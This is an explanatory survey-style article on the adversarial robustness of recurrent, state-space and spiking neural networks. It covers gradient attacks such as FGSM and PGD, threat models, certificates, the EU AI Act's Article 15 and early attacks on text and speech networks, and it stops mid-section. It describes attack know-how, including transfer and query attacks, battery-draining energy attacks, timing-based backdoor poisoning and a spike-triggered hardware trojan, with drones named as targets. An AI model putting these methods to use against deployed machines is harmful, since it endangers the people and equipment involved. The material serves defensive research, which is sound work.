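# Adversarial robustness of recurrent and spiking neural networks

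## How recurrent and spiking networks work and what an adversarial input is

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep its output correct when someone makes small changes to its input to cause an error. Much of the early research dealt with networks that process one still image at a time. Recurrent and spiking networks process input that arrives over time, such as speech, sensor readings or a stream of brightness changes from a camera, and they carry an internal state from each moment to the next. Because of this state, an attacker who changes the input at one moment can alter the output later. Engineers use or have proposed these networks for tracking moving objects and steering machines, where a wrong output can cause physical damage.

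### Networks that carry a state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item per time step. At each step it computes a new state $h_t$ from the old state and the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ has the same weights at every step, and a last layer turns the state into an output. Simple versions are hard to train on long sequences. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with a memory cell $c_t$ and three gates. In the standard form that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out, the cell and the output $y_t$ follow

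$$c_t = g^{\text{forget}}_t \odot c_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = g^{\text{out}}_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $z_t$ is the new content on offer. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell content survives, the input gate how much new content enters, and the output gate how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. Since the input feeds the gates as well as the content, an attacker can influence both what the cell stores and how long it stores it. Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of this design over 5,400 training runs. None was significantly better than the standard one, and the forget gate was among the parts that mattered most. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common simplification,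 merges the input and forget gates into one.

State-space models, such as S4 from *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) and the later Mamba, make the new state a weighted sum of the old state and the new input, which Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write for Mamba's second version, in slightly different notation, as

$$h_t = r_t\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, v_t\, x_t, \qquad r_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}$$

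Here $v_t$ holds the weights on the input, the positive number $\lambda$ sets how fast the state decays, and the output is a weighted sum of the state's entries. In Mamba the input sets the step size $\Delta_t$, and a larger $\Delta_t$ makes the old state fade faster and gives the current input more weight.

### The spiking neuron

In a spiking network each neuron keeps a voltage, its membrane potential, and sends a spike (a 1 rather than a 0) when the potential crosses a threshold. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write it for a single input as

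$$U[t] = \beta\, U[t-1] + W X[t] - \theta\, S[t-1]$$

$$S[t] = 1 \text{ if } U[t] > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $U$ is the membrane potential, $X$ the input, $W$ its weight, $S$ the output spike and $\theta$ the threshold. The leak $\beta$ is the fraction of the potential that remains from one step to the next. The last term, the reset, subtracts the threshold after a spike.

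Take $\beta = 0.9$ and $\theta = 1$, the values in *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), with a weight of 0.5 and a neuron that starts at zero. It receives an input of 1 for three steps and then nothing:

| Step | Input | Left after leak | Weighted input | Reset | New potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
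| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.355 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −1 | 0.22 | 0 |

At step 2 the potential is just below the threshold, so the neuron spikes at step 3. A slightly stronger input would have made it spike at step 2.

Some authors use a hard reset, which sets the potential to zero after a spike, so the neuron in the table would end at 0 instead of 0.22. Others drop the leak ($\beta = 1$), which is common on low-power chips because it saves a multiplication. The drawback, as Eshraghian and colleagues point out, is that an event from ten seconds ago then counts as much as one from a second ago. An attacker's disturbance would therefore not fade by itself.

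A spiking network is a special case of a recurrent network. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) show this in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* by rewriting the spiking network's equations in recurrent form. This holds even when no neuron's output feeds back to its own layer, because each neuron's membrane potential still depends on its value at the previous step. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) calls this implicit recurrence and uses "explicit recurrence" only for feedback connections.

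### How input reaches a spiking network

A spiking network runs over a series of time steps, so an engineer has to convert a still image into an input for each step. The simplest way is direct encoding, which presents the same image at every step. The first layer computes real numbers from the pixels, and the spiking neurons after it turn these into spikes. In rate encoding, each pixel instead emits spikes at random, with a probability at each step that increases with the pixel's brightness. If the probability equals the brightness, a pixel with brightness 0.8 emits about eight spikes in ten steps, and their timing varies each time the network runs.

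In *Rate Coding or Direct Coding*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) trained the same architectures with rate and direct encoding. Direct encoding gave higher accuracy, especially with few time steps. On a modelled chip, rate encoding used about 62% less energy for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and about 35% less for a larger one that classifies colour photographs. Under direct encoding, an attacker's small change in brightness passes straight into the first layer, whereas under rate encoding it only changes the probability of spikes.

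The third form of input comes from event cameras and needs no artificial time axis. An event camera takes no frames. Each pixel works on its own and reports an event whenever the logarithm of its brightness $I$ has moved by a set contrast threshold $C$ since its last event. The condition in *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) comes to

$$\log I_{\text{now}} - \log I_{\text{last}} = p\, C$$

where $I_{\text{last}}$ is the brightness at the pixel's previous event and the polarity $p$ is +1 for brighter and −1 for darker. The event records the pixel's position, the time and the polarity. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a pixel fires when its brightness rises by about 22%, whether the scene is dim or bright. A pixel that sees no change sends nothing. According to the survey *Event-based Vision* (2019), the timing is accurate to around a microsecond, and the dynamic range is about 140 decibels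 against 60 for an ordinary camera. In ratios between the brightest and the darkest light the sensor can handle, that is ten million to one against a thousand to one.

Most software cannot process events one by one, so engineers sort them into time bins. A camera of 128 by 128 pixels with two polarities and eight bins yields a grid of 262,144 cells. In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish integer grids, which count the events in each cell, from binary grids, which record only whether any event occurred there. The choice affects what counts as a small change. An attacker can only flip a binary cell, not change it slightly, so the natural limit is on the number of flips.

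### Gradients through time and through spikes

Training a network requires a loss $L$, a number that is large when the output is wrong, and its gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss. The standard way to compute this gradient for networks with a state is backpropagation through time. It unrolls the network into one copy per time step, all with the same weights, runs the copies forward in order, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the last copy to the first. The computer must store the activity of every neuron at every step until the backward pass is done.

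An attacker can use the same procedure with the weights held fixed, and ask how the loss responds to the input. If the loss depends only on the final state $h_T$, the gradient for the input at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The long product in the middle measures how much of an early change survives to the end. For a leaky neuron that does not spike, every factor is $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, about 35% of a change remains after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. In an LSTM, the corresponding factor along the memory cell is the forget gate's value. When it stays near 1, an early disturbance can reach a much later output almost undiminished.

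Spikes prevent the chain rule from producing a useful gradient. A spiking neuron's output is a step function of its potential, flat below the threshold and flat above it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. One zero factor makes the whole product zero, and the gradient then doesn't show which way to change the input or the weights.

The common way round this is a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the hard threshold, so the network still sends real spikes, while the backward pass puts the slope of some smooth or at least gradual function in place of the true derivative. Kim and colleagues use a triangle:

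$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial U} \approx \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{U - \theta}{\theta}\right|\right)$$

For the neuron in the table this gives 0.95 at step 2, where the potential almost reached the threshold, and only 0.22 at step 4. The idea is that a neuron close to firing is one whose output a small change could flip. Other authors prefer a bell-shaped curve derived from the arctangent,

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

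where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the peak is. With any of these curves, a neuron whose potential stays far below the threshold receives almost no gradient.

Spiking networks train well with a surrogate in place of the true gradient, but the surrogate isn't guaranteed to point an attacker towards the most damaging input. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude that attacks with badly shaped surrogates have made spiking networks look much more robust than they are.

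### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. Formally, the attacker of a classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, within a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

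The subscript $p$ determines how to measure the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the usual choice for images, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With ten thousand inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the shift is 300 times the size of an average weight, although no single input has moved noticeably. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The argument requires only that the network behave roughly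 linearly, and the paper lists LSTMs among the networks designed to do so because it makes them easier to train.

The same reasoning gives a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every entry by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

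Goodfellow and colleagues attacked images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

The neuron in the table shows how this works. Suppose an attacker wants it to spike at step 2. Raising either of the first two inputs raises the potential at that step, so the method adds $\varepsilon$ to both. With $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the potential at step 2 rises from 0.95 to 1.007 and the neuron fires. The reset then leaves too little potential for a spike at step 3. A 6% change has moved the spike one step earlier, which changes the input to any later neuron that depends on its timing.

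For real networks one step is often not enough, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any entry that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may try several. A binary event grid doesn't allow small steps, so attacks there tend to use the gradient to score the cells and then flip the highest-scoring ones. All of these are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients.

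Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary image networks, whose gradients are exact, and does not automatically carry over to spiking networks, where every gradient passes through a surrogate.

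### Measuring robustness, training for it and proving it

Studies report the outcome of attacks as robust accuracy or attack success rate, which are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces a wrong output, so it depends on which inputs the study attacks. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and an attack turns 630 of those into errors. Robust accuracy is 27%, since 270 of the 1,000 are still correct. The success rate is 70% if the study attacks only the inputs that the network had right, but 73% if it counts every wrong output among all 1,000. None of these figures is very informative unless the study also names the attack and its budget.

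The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the engineer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct label for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem over the network's weights $w$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD approximates in practice. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs PGD returns. Madry and colleagues' best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Training with random noise does not give the same protection. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, whereas adversarial training reduced the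 error to 17.9%. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation for a network with a state, because each step of the inner attack needs a full forward and backward pass through time. Research on spiking networks commonly uses only five PGD steps per training example, so the networks are trained against a rough approximation of the worst case.

A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail. PGD returns one point within the budget, and the loss at that point is only a lower bound on the worst loss an attacker could reach. When the loss stays low, the network may be robust, or its gradients may have misled the attacker, a common problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients, which adapted attacks can get around.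 Kim and colleagues report a similar effect in their comparison of encodings. Rate encoding kept up to about 20% more accuracy under attack, but they attribute this to the random spike generator, which has no derivative and left the attacker with an approximate gradient. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the output for a given input, so it also covers attacks that do not exist yet. One can be worked out by hand for the neuron in the table. If no input moves by more than 0.05, the potential stays below 0.53 at step 1 and below 0.998 at step 2, exceeds 1.28 at step 3, and stays below 0.31 at step 4. The neuron therefore spikes only at step 3 under any attack within that budget. The guarantee does not extend to other inputs or to a budget of 0.06, where an attack does exist.

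### Why engineers want these networks for tracking and control

Tracking a moving object or steering a machine requires memory of past readings, since a single reading rarely shows speed or direction. A network with a state keeps this information in a fixed amount of memory. Lahoti and colleagues contrast state-space models, which need the same amount of memory however long they run, with transformers, the design behind most large language models, whose memory use grows with the length of the sequence. A fast response is also important, because a controller that reacts late can make a machine unstable. Event cameras help because each pixel signals a change when it happens instead of at the next frame.

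The main argument for spiking networks is that they use little energy. On chips built for them, a neuron that does not spike causes almost no computation, so energy use rises with the number of spikes. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, estimate that one run of a network that recognises hand gestures from event-camera data uses about 9 millijoules. They base this on the published figure of 23.6 picojoules per synaptic operation (one spike arriving at one connection) for Intel's Loihi chip, so the estimate corresponds to about 380 million operations. They list drones, obstacle avoidance and wearable heart monitors among the intended uses of spiking networks.

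Some spiking networks already control flying robots. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports a spiking network that estimated and controlled the attitude of a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, at 500 updates per second. The network learned by imitating an existing controller and ran on an ordinary Cortex-M7 microcontroller. *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2026) addresses untethered flight with the whole controller on board. Both systems are closed loops, in which the network's output moves the robot, which changes the network's next input. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* describes spiking flight control as an emerging technology and not yet a standard tool.

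## What attackers can change and what safety rules require

A result about adversarial robustness holds only for a particular threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, what they know and what they are trying to achieve. Many studies do not state one. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on brain-inspired hardware and the spiking networks that run on it, notes that device-level research often reports robustness without defining the attacker's knowledge, access or objective. For networks that carry a state, threat models differ mainly in five ways.

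| Axis | Option | Example | Plausible against a deployed machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Pixel or sensor values | Adding up to 8/255 to each pixel | Only with access to the data link |
| What changes | Events added or deleted | Deleting 50 events from a recorded gesture | Mostly needs the data link, but flashing lights add events |
| What changes | Event timing | Moving events by a few milliseconds | Mostly needs the data link |
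| What changes | The scene | Putting stickers on a road sign | Yes |
| When | In hindsight | Computing the attack from a whole recording | Only if the attacker supplies the recording |
| When | Live | Altering each reading as it arrives | Yes |
| How many steps | One frame | Changing frame 12 of 50 | Rarely |
| How many steps | Many frames | Keeping a printed pattern in view | Yes |
| Knowledge | White-box | Computing gradients from the weights | If the weights are public or stolen |
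| Knowledge | Query access | Testing inputs on a purchased copy | Yes, on a bench |
| Knowledge | Transfer | Attacking a home-made network and reusing the result | Yes |
| Goal | Any wrong output | Making a "wave" register as anything else | Yes, but it may do no harm |
| Goal | A chosen wrong output | Making every gesture register as "stop" | Yes |
| Goal | A physical failure | Steering a drone into a wall | Yes |
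| Goal | Higher energy use | Causing extra spikes that drain the battery | Yes |

### What the attacker alters

Most experiments change the numbers that the network receives, which requires access to a stored recording or to the link between sensor and network. On a deployed robot, an attacker with that access could usually send false readings of any size, but researchers keep the changes small so that they can safely assume the correct answer has stayed the same and count a new output as an error.

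Attackers outside the laboratory often don't limit themselves to small changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

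An attacker can change the scene without access to the electronics. Vassilev and colleagues list printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that misled a road sign classifier. Such changes have to work at different distances, angles and light levels. With an event camera, they must also produce changes in brightness, because the pixels report nothing else. A sticker does this only while it or the camera moves, but a flashing light does it even when both are still.

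The usual image budget of 8/255 has no direct meaning for binary events, since an attacker can only flip a cell. Any maximum-change limit below 1 allows the attacker nothing, and a limit of 1 allows the attacker to flip every cell in the grid. A limit $k$ on the number of flips avoids this:

$$\sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le k, \qquad x'_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $x_i$ is the original value of cell $i$ and $x'_i$ is its value after the attack. An attacker can flip ten cells in the grid of 262,144 cells described earlier in about $4 \times 10^{47}$ ways.

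The number of events that the same image budget can trigger at the camera depends on the pixel's original brightness. Suppose that pixel values are proportional to light and that the camera's contrast threshold is 0.2. Raising a pixel from 128 to 136, out of 255, changes the logarithm of its brightness by 0.06, which triggers no event on its own. The same step of 8/255 from 16 to 24 changes the logarithm by 0.41, enough for two events.

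Counting flips measures changes in timing poorly. Moving an event to an empty cell flips two cells, whether the event moves by one time bin or across the whole recording, and moving it within its bin flips none. A study of attacks that retime spikes therefore needs a separate limit on how far each event may move in time.

### When the attacker acts, and for how long

An attacker who works in hindsight chooses the change at step $t$ after seeing the whole input. A live attacker has seen only what has arrived so far:

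$$\delta_t = a_t(x_1, \dots, x_T) \quad \text{(hindsight)}, \qquad \delta_t = a_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) \quad \text{(live)}$$

where $a_t$ is the attacker's rule for step $t$. Ordinary PGD on a recording works in hindsight. The gradient for an early input contains a factor for every later step, and those factors depend on inputs that have not yet arrived when a live attacker must act. In an LSTM, for instance, a later input may close the forget gate and erase the disturbance. An attacker with the full recording can see this coming and put the change elsewhere, but a live attacker has to guess.

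The live attacker also has little time. The network on the palm-sized quadcopter mentioned earlier runs 500 times per second, so each step lasts two milliseconds. One way to avoid both problems is to prepare a single change in advance that works on most inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe such universal perturbations for images, where they also carry over between network architectures.

Attacks computed with hindsight, using the whole input, are sometimes realistic. An attacker who plays a prepared sound file to a speech recogniser supplies the whole input and can take days to compute it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack of this type that made the recogniser transcribe audio as any text the attacker chose, even though the audio was very similar to an existing recording. An attacker targeting a drone in flight would have to predict the camera's input, and the prediction gets worse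 as the attack changes the flight path.

The number of time steps that the attacker may change matters just as much. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, distinguish one-frame attacks from multi-frame attacks, where a frame is the input at one time step. It may be a video image, a word or a time bin of events. For a recording $X = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ and a budget $\varepsilon$ per frame, a one-frame attacker can reach the set

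$$S_1 = \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \big\{X' : \|x'_t - x_t\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x'_s = x_s \text{ for all } s \ne t\big\}$$

and a multi-frame attacker who may change every frame can reach

$$S_2 = \big\{X' : \|x'_t - x_t\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } t\big\}$$

A one-frame attacker may change any one frame but no others. Every one-frame change is also a permitted multi-frame change, so the set of one-frame inputs $S_1$ lies inside the multi-frame set $S_2$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network robust to multi-frame attacks around some input is also robust to one-frame attacks there, but that the converse does not hold. Their only argument against the converse is that nothing is known about the inputs outside $S_1$.

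The spiking neuron worked through earlier is an example. Its potential at step 2 is $0.45\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, which is 0.95 when both inputs are 1, and the neuron spikes when its potential exceeds 1. With a budget of 0.06, changing only the second input raises the potential to 0.98, and changing only the first raises it to 0.977. Neither change causes a spike, and no other one-frame change within this budget alters the spikes. Changing both inputs, as in the earlier attack, makes the neuron fire a step early. A one-frame attacker would need a budget of more than 0.1 to do the same, nearly twice what a multi-frame attacker needs.

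Over longer recordings the gap widens. For a leaky neuron that does not spike, a one-frame attacker can shift the final potential by at most $w\varepsilon$, where $w$ is the input weight. A multi-frame attacker can shift it by

$$w\varepsilon\,(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{T-1}) = w\varepsilon\,\frac{1 - \beta^T}{1 - \beta}$$

With a leak of $\beta = 0.9$, this approaches ten times the one-frame shift. Without a leak, it grows in proportion to the recording's length.

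A physical attacker almost always changes many frames. At 30 frames per second, a one-frame attacker would have to alter the scene for about 33 milliseconds and then restore it. A printed pattern stays in view, but the attacker cannot choose a new one for every frame, so it allows less freedom than $S_2$. Proofs use one-frame budgets mainly because the smaller set is easier to analyse.

### What the attacker knows

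Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box attacker's full knowledge a very strong assumption and justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Attackers can also have this knowledge in practice. Some developers publish their networks, and *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) lists power and timing measurements on a chip among the ways to steal a model.

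An attacker with query access can submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

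Each query to a network with a state takes longer because the network's answer depends on earlier inputs. To compare two inputs fairly, the attacker has to reset the network and play a whole sequence each time. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can do this on a bench, where a thousand one-second sequences take only about 17 minutes. During a flight, however, the attacker cannot return the network to an earlier state and try again.

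A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it and uses the resulting input against the target. Several papers that Vassilev and colleagues review attribute the success of these attacks to different networks learning similar boundaries between classes. Transfer seems one of the more realistic ways to attack a deployed tracker, because its maker may keep the weights secret but use a well-known design and public training data.

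These differences limit what an experiment with one attacker can show about others. A successful white-box attack computed after seeing the whole input proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but an attacker who lacks the weights and must act as the input arrives may never find it. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that an attacker with the weights would also fail. Only a certificate applies to every attacker who stays within its budget, whatever the attacker knows.

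### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce the class the attacker chose. Both definitions come from classification and apply to one output at a time, so they are poor guides to physical damage. A controller that issues 500 commands a second may correct one bad command with the next, but a long series of slightly wrong commands may cause a crash even though no single one looks like a failure. An attack on a robot's observations should therefore count as successful when the robot crashes or fails its task.

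An attacker may also make a network use more energy or time without changing its output. Vassilev and colleagues classify these energy-latency attacks as attacks on availability and note that they need only query access. Spiking networks are an obvious target because their energy use rises with the number of spikes. Such an attack could drain the battery without reducing the network's robust accuracy.

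### Attacks on training and hardware

All the attacks above change only the input, not the network or chip. A backdoor attacker interferes with training so that the network gives a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) built a trigger that alters only the timing of events. They tested it on handwritten digits recorded with an event camera. Moving all of a recording's events into one time bin made the poisoned network assign every digit from the other classes to the attacker's class, but never had this effect on a network trained on clean data. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the chip. Raptis and colleagues designed one that fits within the area of a single neuron. It is activated by a particular spike pattern and then makes the neuron fire continuously, even for all later inputs. Sorrentino and colleagues describe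 fault injection, which disturbs a chip from outside, for example through its supply voltage or with a laser. A certificate against small input changes offers little protection from any of these attacks, because a trojan or fault alters the computation that the certificate describes, and a backdoor's trigger may lie far outside the range of input changes it covers.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

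The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It doesn't name any type of network, so it also covers high-risk systems that use recurrent or spiking networks.

Nolte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that "robustness" in machine learning covers both adversarial changes and natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data that a system meets. Article 15 uses the word mainly for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which makers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. Itaddresses adversarial examples under cybersecurity, where it requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent,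 detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including those that use adversarial examples, poisoned training data or poisoned pre-trained components. It does not name hardware trojans or fault injection, but its general duty to resist third parties who exploit "system vulnerabilities" seems broad enough to include them. The same duty protects a system's performance as well as its outputs, so it may well cover energy attacks.

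Article 15 does not set a test, since it contains no attack budget, list of attacks or minimum robust accuracy. It mentions feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale and whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. A drone with fixed weights also affects its own next input, but only the article's general duties are relevant to it.

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, and a system that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Makers of high-risk systems therefore have no harmonised standard for testing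 robustness. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the provisions themselves, and they intend their analysis to inform both the standards and the benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

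Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to many of the machines that might carry recurrent or spiking networks. The amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained motor vehicles and civil drones. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that only the provisions referred to in Article 2(2) now apply to AI in machinery. In the Act as published in 2024, those provisions do not include Article 15. The Commission has to add the relevant requirements for machinery to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, so the robustness duty for a factory robot will depend on legislation for its sector.

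### Technical standards and NIST's taxonomy

Several technical documents cover narrower subjects. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, which produce certificates. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint document, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. An engineer assessing a network with a state must answer questions that do not arise for a single image, above all how many time steps the attacker may change and whether the budget applies to each step or to the whole recording.

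NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duty. In it, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so their scheme also covers attacks on LSTMs and spiking networks. Their list of common data types includes audio, video, lidar and infrared images, but not event streams. They recommend testing each defence with strong attacks adapted to it. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk.

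On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments open until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. Its abstract mentions neither recurrent nor spiking networks.

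## Attack experiments on recurrent networks

Researchers have attacked recurrent networks that classify film reviews, transcribe speech, recognise movements and forecast electricity use. Most of these attacks follow the network's gradients, which are harder to use over a long sequence than on a single image.

### From an unrolled network to an attack

Backpropagation through time, with the weights held fixed, gives a white-box attacker one gradient $g_t$ for each input step. For small changes the loss rises by about $\sum_t g_t \cdot \delta_t$, and the best way to spread the budget follows from that sum:

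$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_t) \quad \text{(a limit at every step)}$$

$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{\sum_s \|g_s\|_2^2}} \quad \text{(one limit for the recording)}$$

The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when the change is limited separately at each time step, and it then changes every step by the full amount allowed. If a single limit covers the whole recording instead, most of the change goes to the steps with the largest gradients.

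The size of $g_t$ depends on the Jacobians $J_s = \partial h_s / \partial h_{s-1}$, the matrices of derivatives that relate each state to the one before:

$$\|g_t\| \le \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\right\| \, \|J_T\| \, \|J_{T-1}\| \cdots \|J_{t+1}\| \, \left\|\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right\|$$

The norm of a Jacobian is the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between two states. If every step stretches differences by 10%, a change fifty steps before the end has about 117 times the effect of the same change at the end. If every step shrinks them, the effect of an early change fades, as in the leaky neuron described earlier.

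A step can be harmful even if its gradient is tiny. An LSTM gate that is almost closed barely responds to a very small change, so the gradient through it is close to zero, but a larger change within the perturbation budget may open it. A huge gradient can also be misleading, because it may hold only for changes much smaller than the budget.

Sources disagree about whether LSTMs prevent vanishing gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) argues that gradients for long-term dependencies cannot vanish in an LSTM, because it adds to its old state instead of recomputing it. However, *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) found that on raw audio, even with LSTM layers, the gradients for the first 60,000 data points were close to zero, so the attack changed only the end of the recording. The forget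 gate probably explains this, since at a constant value of 0.999 it would leave about $10^{-26}$ of a disturbance after 60,000 steps.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists vanishing and exploding gradients among the causes of gradient masking and gives some checks for it. Without masking, a gradient-based attack should beat one that uses no gradients, more iterations should raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should bring it to 100%.

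### Early attacks on text and speech

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The network represented each word by 128 numbers. The gradient shows in which direction to move each number, but most combinations of numbers correspond to no word. The attack therefore chose, from a dictionary of 10,000 words, the one whose difference from the original best matched the desired directions, and it went on replacing words until the label flipped. (Attacks on malware detectors replace or insert program calls in a similar way, which a defence called sequence squeezing tries to prevent.)

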